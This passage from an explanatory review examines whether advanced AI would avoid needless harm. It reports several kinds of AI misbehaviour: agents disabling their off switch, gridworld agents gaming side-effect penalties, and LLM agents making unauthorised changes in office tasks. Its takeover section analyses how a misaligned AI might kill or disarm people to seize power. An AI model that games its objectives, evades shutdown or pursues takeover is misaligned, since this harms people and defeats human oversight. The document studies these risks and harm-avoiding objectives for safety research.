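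A peace treaty wouldn't help, because after a successful attack no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could, for example, earn computing time by developing a vaccine, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each exchange is worth only 3 to each side, but exchanges can continue indefinitely, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, which is more than it could have gained by attacking.

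This requires both sides to expect a long future together. If each exchange had a chance p of being the last, the expected total from trading would be 3/p, which is more than 5,000 only if p is below 0.0006. It also requires trust, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein accept this and argue that granting AIs rights would help humans signal that they intend to cooperate.

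The cost of fighting also affects whether AIs would prefer peace. Suppose that a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and that each side had an even chance of winning the rest. Each side could expect 40 percent from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gave each more than 40 percent. If the AIs instead had a 90 percent chance of winning, they could expect 72 percent and humans only 8, so a peace deal might leave humans with very little. If the AIs were certain to win and the war destroyed nothing, they could expect everything and would gain nothing from a deal.

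Salib and Goldstein agree that self-interest wouldn't restrain an arbitrarily powerful AI, but they think it would restrain all but the most powerful. Even an AI that was better than people at every task might gain by letting them maintain its server farms while it did more valuable work. That stops being true if the AI is short of something people need to survive, such as energy. Bostrom is more worried about relying on such incentives. He warns that an agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will turn on people as soon as it expects to do better without them.

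### Would it come to see that harm is wrong?

Suppose that there are moral truths, that reasoning can discover them, and that anyone who fully grasps them is motivated to act on them. Suppose also that one of these truths is that needless harm is wrong. A sufficiently intelligent agent would then avoid needless harm even when nobody could punish it and self-interest would not stop it. A little moral insight might be enough, since the guard robot would spare the intruder if its w were above 0.034.

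Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, point out that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. Someone raised to care only about counting sand could come to see that as a mistake. An AI that was better than people at every kind of thinking should be able to do the same.

Müller and Cannon distinguish *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal, from *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The orthogonality thesis is plausible for instrumental intelligence, but they think the fear of AI escaping human control depends on general intelligence. A program can play chess better than anyone without any information about the world outside the board. They conclude that the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity fails because it uses "intelligence" in two senses.

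An agent can reflect on its goals and still keep them, or replace them with worse ones. People sometimes improve their goals, but this doesn't prove that every intelligent agent must. A guard robot also doesn't need general intelligence to shoot someone. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to explain how reflection could lead to ethics. He starts with the difficulty of specifying a goal completely. An AI meant to make as many paperclips as possible has to know whether staples count, and whether clips too flimsy to hold paper do. If a paperclip has to be usable, some paper and people must remain, which makes the goal much less dangerous. Programmers can't settle every such detail in advance, so Petersen thinks a superintelligence would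 have to learn its final goals.

This leads to a puzzle that Petersen associates with the philosopher David Hume. To learn a goal, an agent needs a standard for judging whether it has got the goal right. But then meeting that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. Petersen suggests the standard could be *coherence*, or how well the agent's beliefs and goals fit together. Coherence can rule out some goals without being a goal itself.

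To illustrate this, Petersen uses Hortense, a character from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, but once Tuesday arrives she minds it as much as anyone. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen thinks her plans are incoherent, not just eccentric. He then argues that any superintelligence would hold certain beliefs which, together with coherent reasoning, would be enough to make it behave ethically.

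The difficult step is from consistency to concern for other people. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. The guard robot, too, ranks its four options consistently whether w is 1, 0 or −0.1, so consistency alone gives it no reason to adopt one weight over another. Petersen doesn't rely on coherence alone, but the argument then depends mostly on the additional beliefs.

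His argument is more promising for agents with vague instructions. The robot's scoring rule leaves it very little to work out, but a program told to free up space on a server might consider why the company wants the space and conclude that the company also wants to keep its files.

### What the dispute turns on

According to the *Humean theory of motivation*, beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, because action also requires a desire. A robot might believe that shooting an intruder is wrong, but that belief won't stop it unless it also wants to avoid doing wrong. An *amoralist* is someone who understands moral claims but isn't moved by them. If an amoralist can be highly intelligent, then intelligence doesn't guarantee that an agent will prefer less harm.

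A defender of moral convergence can answer that the amoralist knows which acts people call wrong, but would care if he fully grasped why they were wrong. Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could survive even if this were true. A moral belief might motivate an agent, but a stronger desire could outweigh it. A very intelligent agent might never acquire the belief, or might lack some faculty that moral understanding requires and still be an excellent planner. Calling such an agent irrational wouldn't make it less dangerous.

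The two sides therefore disagree about whether an agent can understand exactly what it is doing to someone, reason without error, and still not care. Bostrom thinks it can, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model includes such agents. Moral convergence requires that it can't, at least above some level of intelligence. Salib and Goldstein don't have to take a side, because their proposal requires only that AIs respond to incentives.

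Even if understanding morality did motivate an agent to act on it, the moral truth might not be what people hope. If Steinhoff is right about necessity, an agent with perfect moral insight might see less wrong with shooting a culpable attacker. Müller and Cannon mention the more extreme possibility that the most ethical action would be to end the human species.

Self-interest restrains an AI only while it needs people or has something to fear from them. Moral understanding, if it restrains an AI at all, does so only once the AI understands enough. Weapons, speed and large numbers of copies could make an AI powerful long before then. In the meantime, people's safety would depend on how much weight its designers or its training had given to avoiding harm.

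## Would an AI that took power from people choose a way that spared them?

An AI could take power from people without killing them, by gaining control of the armies, factories and power stations and leaving people no say in what happened next. That would still be a catastrophe, but if it served the AI's aims about as well as killing everyone, it would be the less harmful alternative.

The main writers on this question all regard an AI takeover as a serious danger, but they disagree about how many people would survive it. Much of the disagreement is about whether an AI that cared very slightly about people would spare them.

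### If the AI gives people no weight

Nate Soares helped develop the model of an agent that extracts resources from regions it doesn't care about. In a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) applies the same reasoning to people. He considers a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that is completely indifferent to humanity. It could use the energy in living things. The Sun contains far more energy, but the AI could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), the Earth would freeze and everyone would die as a side effect.

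Soares also thinks the AI would have a reason to kill people deliberately. People who had built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could be a serious rival. The AI could spare people and watch them closely enough to prevent this, but Soares expects killing them to be easier.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, responds to the objection that the solar system is too big for an AI to need the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), he calculates that the Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. He compares an AI leaving a gap in its solar collectors for that light to Bernard Arnault giving someone $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford the gift, but that doesn't mean he would make it, and Yudkowsky argues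 that the same is true of the AI.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think people could pay for the sunlight. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but they assume that both countries go on existing. Horses could still work after the car was invented, but owners sent many of them to glue factories because their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay. An AI might similarly be able to produce more with the sunlight than people could.

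Yudkowsky argues that if an AI were content with a few power stations, developers would consider it a failure and build a more ambitious one. His example of ambition is o1, an OpenAI model that was given a hacking test in which the target computer had failed to start. The model found a way to start it and retrieved the answer. This is evidence of persistence, but it falls far short of showing that an AI would try to enclose the Sun.

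Yudkowsky and Soares make a fuller case in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, describes their comparison with orangutans. Most people would like orangutans to thrive, other things being equal, but people still destroy their habitat for the land. The comparison also partly supports the view that an AI would spare people, because orangutans still exist despite losing much of their forest, and some people spend money on protecting them.

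### How little it would cost to spare people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in a comment on the post. He thinks an AI takeover has about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, but he doesn't think Soares's reasons justify a number anywhere near that high.

Christiano argues that an AI would give up very little by sparing people. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill a lot of people incidentally. Keeping the Earth livable might delay the expansion by about a month. The AI would lose some resources during that month, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies out of reach, but Christiano estimates that killing people would increase its resources by only between a trillionth and a billionth.

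Write ε for the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and k for the largest share it would give up to do so. It spares them if

k > ε.

Soares and Yudkowsky are right that if k is zero, the AI won't give up anything to spare people. But if ε is a billionth, a k of two billionths is enough for the AI to spare them, and Christiano thinks most human societies would pass a similar test. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on preserving the environment, and even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

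Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all. He thinks getting an AI to care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as getting it to share human values completely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) and the discussion below it, he considers a small concern for people reasonably likely even if developers align their systems only as far as is commercially useful, and points out that humans have some respect for the wishes of weaker creatures. One reader objected that this generalises from a single example. That is fair, but these systems learn from human writing, so the example is at least relevant.

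### A share of the total or a fixed amount

Another reader of Greenblatt's notes saw a gap in the argument. If sparing the Earth meant giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI would lose a tiny share of the total, but that share is about a hundred billion stars. An AI that adds up value star by star, and values humanity as much as a million stars, would take the galaxy rather than spare the Earth.

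The agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem makes the same kind of comparison, however many resources it already has. A bigger universe is worse for people facing such an agent, because the agent then loses more galaxies by delaying a month.

Greenblatt answers that he means a different kind of caring, in which an AI might be willing to spend a billionth of its resources on people however much it had. Many people's morality works somewhat like this. He doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. A critic in the same discussion called it "absolutely bonkers" to expect a superintelligence to have this human insensitivity to scale, because the insensitivity would interfere with other abilities.

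The critic may be right about superintelligence in general, but the objection shows that slight concern isn't enough by itself. The AI's concern has to grow with its wealth, or it needs something like a rule against killing that it won't break for a small relative gain. Researchers could test whether training produces either by offering a model larger and larger gains for the same harm to people and seeing whether it ever accepts. They would still have to show that its answers predict what a much more powerful system would do.

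### Concern for people as they are

An AI could also care about something close to humanity and still get rid of the humans. Soares compares this with people who want to preserve nature but also end the suffering of wild animals, and who might change nature beyond recognition. On the book's website, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* similarly warns that an AI that preferred to preserve humans would probably want to make some "edits" to them. The agent in the Bit Universe also rewrote a region it cared about.

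Greenblatt answers that the relevant concern is respect for what existing people want. He thinks humans who discovered aliens living on a planet probably wouldn't do something to them that the aliens considered as bad as death. Another participant doubted this, because many humans would want to intervene if, for example, a whole alien culture wanted to turn itself, children included, into paperclips.

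An AI that cared very little about people might scan their brains and run them as software, because that could take fewer resources than keeping their bodies alive. Greenblatt estimates that the scanning option might take a trillionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people's bodies alive would probably take well under a billionth. Greenblatt counts being scanned as death if the person wouldn't accept it after thinking it over. Even if the AI kept people physically alive, it might put them in shelters and let the oceans boil.

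### When sparing people is expensive

The estimates of a billionth apply to an AI that has already won. Before then, sparing people could cost much more.

Suppose that killing most people would raise the AI's chance of taking over by one percentage point. Sparing them would mean giving up, in expectation, a hundredth of what it would gain from taking over. An AI willing to give up only a thousandth for people's sake would still kill them. Greenblatt accepts that if an AI cares only very slightly about people, this is unlikely to prevent such deaths.

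It is unclear whether killing people would help an AI take power. Greenblatt points out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, because violence can provoke resistance. An AI could also build its control gradually, and killing people early would only put that at risk. His critics reply that a coup leader usually needs people to rule, whereas an AI with enough robots doesn't. One expects an AI only slightly smarter than humanity to release a deadly virus as soon as it could manage without human workers, because otherwise people might launch missiles or build a competing AI.

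A weaker AI might be more dangerous in this respect than a stronger one. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could keep people from threatening it using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter on Soares's post calculated that even several superintelligent guards for every person would not take a large share of them. Soares's argument about rivals is strongest for an AI that is indifferent to people or not yet secure, because an AI that was both secure and slightly concerned about people would have the resources to guard them.

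Competition between AIs could also mean that an AI can't spare people without giving up a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two AIs have the same number of factories and each doubles its number every month. If one stops building factories for a month to make shelters for people, its rival will end the month with twice as many. If the two later divide everything in proportion to their factories, the pause will have cut the first AI's share from a half to a third. If both had paused, each would still get half.

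Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. His scenario is safer in one way, since an AI without rivals has no need to hurry. To judge which of them is right, we could look at how close the leading AI developers are in capability and whether their systems can make and keep agreements.

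People would also probably fight back if they could see that an AI's factories were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, and the AI would then have a reason to kill them deliberately, not just as a side effect. To avoid that, it would have to disarm them first or build the shelters before the damage became obvious.

### Payment from somebody else

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if some other powerful agent wanted it to. For example, it might one day meet aliens who would trade for living humans. Christiano and Greenblatt also take seriously *acausal trade*, in which agents that can't communicate still cooperate because each can predict what the other would do.

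In one version of the argument, a civilisation somewhere keeps control of its AI. It could then simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that had really defeated its makers couldn't be sure it wasn't in such a simulation, so it would have a slight reason to be kind too. Sparing people would take so few of the AI's resources that a slight reason might be enough.

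Soares finds some of this reasoning confused, though he considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, which wouldn't keep anyone's body alive. A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly objected that other agents might pay for humans in storage or in a zoo. Greenblatt thinks it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered about as bad as death. A bargain also can't help anyone who died in the takeover before the AI thought of making it.

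### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt puts numbers on each cause of death, assuming that misaligned AIs have taken over. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He groups killing people to remove a threat with killing them to win, and adds the possibility that an AI wants people dead, perhaps because its training gave it a strange preference about humans.

| Cause | Chance that many people die | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people killed |
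|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| AI wants people dead | 8% | 4% | not given |
| Takeover and keeping power | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes together | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The takeover figures assume that industrial expansion hasn't already caused extinction. For the total, he takes the 25 percent chance of extinction and assumes that about 35 percent of people die in the other cases:

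0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The figures for industrial expansion depend mainly on an estimated 85 percent chance that the AI has at least a small motivation to keep people alive, either from its own concern or from trade. The estimated chance that a small motivation fails anyway is about 20 percent, because the AI might be impatient, be racing a rival, or never get around to it. Large organisations are bad at carrying out minor priorities, even ones that take few resources, and an AI might be as well. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.80 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that the AI has the motivation and acts on it. Allowing for the chance that the motivation is large lowers the 20 percent to about 15 percent.

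In the discussion, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough at about 35 percent. He was more confident about acausal trade, at about 75 percent, provided that the AIs care about such trades and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Without trade, the chance that the AI is motivated to spare people and that this motivation is enough would be roughly 0.35 × 0.85, or 30 percent. A reader who finds acausal trade unconvincing should therefore expect many more deaths than Greenblatt does. He became somewhat less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35 percent.

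Better engineering estimates could reduce the uncertainty about how much an AI would lose through delay, and experiments could give some evidence of how much current models care about people. But it is hard to see what evidence anyone could collect about the preferences of distant aliens.

In *Humble Superintelligence* (January 2026), a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel agrees that there is a significant chance of extinction but doubts that it is almost certain. One reason is that superintelligent AIs might count as humanity's worthy descendants, though that would do little for the people they replaced. The other is that people might design a superintelligence to be humble, cautious and multilateral. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current training methods could reliably give an AI such goals.

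## How can an objective make an agent avoid needless harm?

Designers who don't expect an AI to develop enough concern for people by itself can try to write some into its objective. The simplest way is to raise the harm weight w in a scoring rule like the guard robot's. But that rule treats all deaths alike, including those that would have happened whatever the robot did. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) uses a medical example to show what such a rule can miss.

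### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half of the patients with a certain disease survive without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 percent, half of whom survive anyway, so 80 percent survive in all. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent of patients and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Its survival rate is also 80 percent.

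An agent that maximises survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have lived untreated. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's natural ability to survive the disease, these patients make up half of the people it kills, or 10 percent of all patients.

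A patient who cares only about surviving might disagree with the doctors, since the chance of survival is the same with both treatments. The preference for treatment 1 depends on the view that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Richens and colleagues turn that view into an objective, but their mathematics doesn't prove the view is right.

### Benefit minus harm

They measure harm by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if the agent had taken a *default action*, such as giving no treatment. The default action sets the baseline. Let U(y) be how good the actual outcome y is for the patient, and let y* be the outcome under the default. The *counterfactual harm* of the action is then

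h = average of max(0, U(y*) − U(y)).

The average covers everything y* might have been, given what actually happened. A patient whom the treatment helped adds zero to the harm, not a negative amount, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Benefit is the same with the subtraction reversed. Averaging both over all patients gives

(expected utility of the action) − (expected utility of the default) = expected benefit − expected harm.

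If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, suppose treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. An agent that maximises expected utility responds only to this difference, so it is indifferent between the two treatments.

Richens and colleagues make an agent account for harm separately by replacing its utility U with a *harm-penalised utility*, U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's harm aversion.

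| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Any positive λ is enough to make the agent choose treatment 1. If only treatment 2 is available, the size of λ matters. Out of every 100 patients, treatment 2 saves 40 who would have died untreated and kills 10 who would have lived. The agent accepts extra harm only in return for at least 1 + λ times as much extra benefit. If the designer sets λ above 3, the agent therefore leaves everyone untreated, and 30 more patients in every 100 die than with treatment 2.

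The guard robot's w has much the same effect as λ, as long as the intruder would have lived if the robot had done nothing.

The choice of default can change whether an action counts as harmful. Suppose a doctor's guidelines require treatment 1 and the doctor gives nothing. The doctor's expected harm is zero compared with no treatment, but 0.3 compared with treatment 1. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever is asking about the harm, and they would use no treatment as the default for a passer-by with no duty to help. An AI system that neglects its duties will therefore look harmless if its designers have made inaction the default.

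### What the theorems prove

Richens and colleagues call an action *strictly harmful* if another available action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. This is close to the definition of a needlessly harmful option, but it uses the user's utility instead of the aim. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful whenever treatment 1 is available.

An agent that maximises U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is any number above zero, never takes a strictly harmful action. An action is strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much utility and less harm. That other action would have a higher score, so the agent would not choose the harmful one.

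The more surprising theorem is about *factual* objectives, which score an action using only the circumstances, the action and the outcome that occurred. Survival rates, profits, user ratings and the guard robot's score are all factual. Richens and colleagues argue that for any factual objective, the world could change so that maximising the objective becomes strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains afterwards.

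For example, suppose the two treatments swapped properties in a second world, so that treatment 1 caused the allergic reactions. Survival is still 80 percent on either treatment and 50 percent without treatment. Under a factual objective based only on treatment and survival, each option's score is the same in both worlds. An objective that correctly favours treatment 1 in the first world therefore wrongly favours it in the second. Retraining doesn't help, because the survival data are identical.

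The theorem assumes that there are at least two actions besides the default, and that the user's preferences among these three actions depend on their outcomes. For any two of them, the best possible result of one must be better than the worst possible result of the other. This condition fails if, for example, a patient would rather die treated than live untreated.

The result proves that a damaging change exists, not that one is likely. Richens and colleagues also call an objective harmful if even one of the policies that maximise it is harmful, so ties count against it. For an agent that maximises the user's own utility, only ties can cause this problem, since an action with strictly the highest expected utility can't be strictly harmful. An objective that always favoured the default would also avoid the problem, because no action is less harmful than the default by this measure, but it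 would be of little use in a hospital, where the agent would never treat anyone. The proof excludes that case by restricting the agent's choices.

A hospital would also normally record that a patient died of an allergic reaction, and a factual objective could penalise such deaths. The theorem applies to that objective too, but the change that would make the objective fail may be less likely.

Penalising risk is a poor substitute for penalising harm. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and can expect a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. An assistant that subtracts a penalty for variance never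 makes the trade, however large the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it tries to reduce even the market's ordinary ups and downs. An assistant with enough harm aversion makes the trade, which can't leave Alice worse off than if it had done nothing.

### Choosing a drug dose

Richens and colleagues applied the method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to randomised trial data. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. Harm here means ending up with worse symptoms than on no drug.

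The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With λ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Doses with 0.2 percent less expected improvement than the maximum halved the harm, and doses with 2 percent less cut it by 90 percent.

These are large percentages of a small amount of harm. With the parameters that Richens and colleagues list, their formula gives an expected harm of only about 0.005 points on the symptom scale at 19.3 mg, against an expected improvement of about 10 points, so it takes a large λ to move the dose by 2 mg. The calculation also ignores side effects that don't show up as worse symptoms. It is still a useful example of weighed necessity, because an agent that pursues the last 2 percent of effectiveness does ten times as much harm as one that gives it up.

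### A rival account of harm

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a *default utility*, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action harms someone if the outcome is below that level and taking that action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. By this definition, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters can normally expect one, but merely fails to benefit a waiter in a country where nobody tips.

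Beckers and colleagues also define causation so that an action can cause an outcome that would have happened anyway. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone had done nothing, so simply comparing the two outcomes shows no harm. Beckers and colleagues instead ask what would have happened if the drone had held back while certain other facts stayed as they actually were, including that the rebels killed nobody. The refugees would have lived, so the drone harmed them.

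Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict with a more complicated version of their measure, which leaves out the effect of the bombing on what the rebels do. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeler too much freedom, because no rule determines which effects to leave out. Richens and colleagues reply that no single rule would work. In one of their examples, a thief steals $1 from a man, which stops a second thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots a captive to spare him death by torture. Both acts prevent something worse and have the same causal structure, but most people would probably say that the thief harmed his victim and hesitate to say that the shooter harmed his.

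Researchers also disagree about how many alternatives to consider. Richens and colleagues compare an action with one default, while Beckers and colleagues consider everything the agent could have done. Richens and colleagues think the broader comparison counts too many actions as harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning in a river watched by two enemy sharpshooters. One will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies, though he would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues' definition holds fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, so it counts the officer's choice as a cause of the death and therefore a harm.

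The two treatments show the same difference. *Quantifying Harm* (2022), a companion to the paper by Beckers and colleagues, extends their definition to amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues point out that treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because some of the patients it fails to cure would have lived on treatment 2. If a death counts as a harm whenever another choice would have saved the patient, each treatment harms 16 percent of patients, so the measure no longer distinguishes between them. It also doesn't help a doctor who can't tell in advance which patients are allergic.

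Richens and colleagues' approach is therefore more useful for an agent that must choose before it knows the outcome. Beckers and colleagues also acknowledge that their definition is computationally intractable in general, though they expect real cases to involve few variables. Their definition is better suited to working out afterwards what went wrong, as another of their examples shows. A self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its software assumes that the driver, Bob, needs 10 seconds to react, so it considers only doing nothing or steering into the safety fence. It steers into the fence and injures Bob, who would have been hurt much more badly in the collision.

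On their definition, the car harmed Bob but did not *strictly* harm him, because the only alternative was worse. (Richens and colleagues use "strictly" in a different sense.) Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right about his driving, adding that third option makes the harm strict. The manufacturer and Bob disagree about which options should be considered.

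### Penalties for side effects

A different approach is to penalise an agent for changing the world more than its task requires, without specifying which changes are bad. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, illustrate the aim with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room should walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break some eggs. A flat ban on irreversible actions would rule out the omelette, so they subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

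reward − β × (deviation from the baseline).

The penalty has to be larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds by walking through the vase, but smaller than the reward for making the omelette.

One way to measure deviation is to ask whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. The trouble is that breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so breaking a hundred adds nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore propose *relative reachability*, which counts how many possible states of the world the agent has put out of reach:

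deviation = average over all states s of max(0, R(baseline; s) − R(now; s)).

R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s. It is 1 if the agent is already at s, shrinks slightly with each extra step, and is 0 if the agent can never reach s.

Suppose a company's server can be in 100 states, and its old files exist in 50 of them. Deleting the files makes those 50 states unreachable, so the deviation is about 0.5. If the agent archives the files instead, it needs one more step to reach each of those states. If each step reduces R by 1 percent, the deviation is at most 0.005. The agent therefore has a reason to archive the files rather than delete them, even though nobody told it that they matter.

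*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, uses goals instead of states. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(a) be how well the agent could go on to achieve auxiliary goal i if it took action a now. Then

penalty = sum over i of |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(do nothing)|

score = reward − λ × penalty / (sum over i of Qᵢ(do nothing)).

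If two auxiliary goals would each score 10 when the agent does nothing, an action that lowers one score to 4 and leaves the other unchanged has a scaled penalty of 6/20, or 0.3. Wrecking expensive equipment interferes with many possible goals, probably including what the designers really wanted. The formula also penalises increases, because an agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal.

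Neither penalty directly measures harm to people. Killing someone makes many states unreachable, but so might smashing a cabinet of vases, and relative reachability counts every state equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, which would bring back the problem of deciding what matters.

### What the agent compares its actions with

Both penalties need a baseline, and an obvious choice of baseline can make an agent behave absurdly. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in *gridworlds*, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares.

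| Baseline | What the agent compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | It prevents changes that have nothing to do with it |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | It undoes its own good work |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | It can miss delayed effects, and inaction may itself be disastrous |

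In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state, because the person eating it would be an irreversible change.

In another, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets 50 points for taking the vase off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each step the vase stays intact after it would have broken, and 15 such steps remain. An agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone ends up with 35 points. The agent can avoid most of the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break after collecting the 50 points, and some agents in the experiment did this.

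The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing keeps it safe, so the agent isn't penalised for leaving it there. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on the belt, the agent also has to predict what would happen over the following steps. With that addition, relative reachability and attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour in all three main gridworlds.

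Inaction isn't always a safe comparison, however. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill any coffee inside, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling the coffee while driving. The problem is more serious for a guard robot. If the intruder will kill the bystander unless the robot acts, then by this comparison the robot does her no harm by shooting through her to hit the intruder.

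Turner and colleagues also tested their method in gridworlds. Their agent generally reached its goal without side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner, and as few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. But the version that learned without a model of its environment still disabled its off switch, because it looked only one step ahead. These experiments showed the incentives clearly, but they are more than seven years old and used worlds with only a few dozen squares. Computing relative reachability exactly requires a calculation for every pair of states, which is impossible in an environment as complex as a real office or computer network.

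### Attempts with language models

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller models. The agent proposes several actions, along with a cautious one such as doing nothing or deferring to someone else. The more an action's scores differ from those of the cautious one, the more points it loses.

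The method also adjusts λ as it runs. If the target is one violation in 20 actions and the step size is 0.1, λ rises by 0.095 after a violation and falls by 0.005 after each safe action, so it stays level when violations occur at the target rate. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, Overman and Bayati found that actual violation rates were close to the targets. This is much more practical than calculating reachability. But the guarantee covers only the average over a long run, and λ rises only after a violation, so the method could still allow a first violation that kills someone.

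Other researchers train agents on examples of actions they must not produce, as in *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). In its test tasks, none of the trained versions learned to ask when it was unclear which contact the user meant. The paper also notes that most earlier work on risky actions by language-model agents tested the agents without trying to change them. AgentHarm (2025), for example, measures how readily agents carry out openly harmful tasks.

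Agents still commonly cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests of 11 leading models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8 percent when the instructions were ambiguous and averaged 8.4 percent on the other tasks. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 percent included unauthorised changes. An objective that scored only success would not have penalised those changes.

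### What the designers still have to supply

All of these formulas need predictions of what each action would lead to, and most also need a prediction of what would have happened otherwise. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect simulator for this. Richens and colleagues assume a causal model with no hidden common causes, and suggest using an upper limit on the harm when no such model is available. Survival data alone put that limit at 20 percent of patients for both of the treatments, so an agent relying on it could not tell which was safer. Language models may be able to supply rougher predictions. In ToolEmu, a test from 2024, one model imitates the tools that another is using, so testers can see dangerous actions without any real damage.

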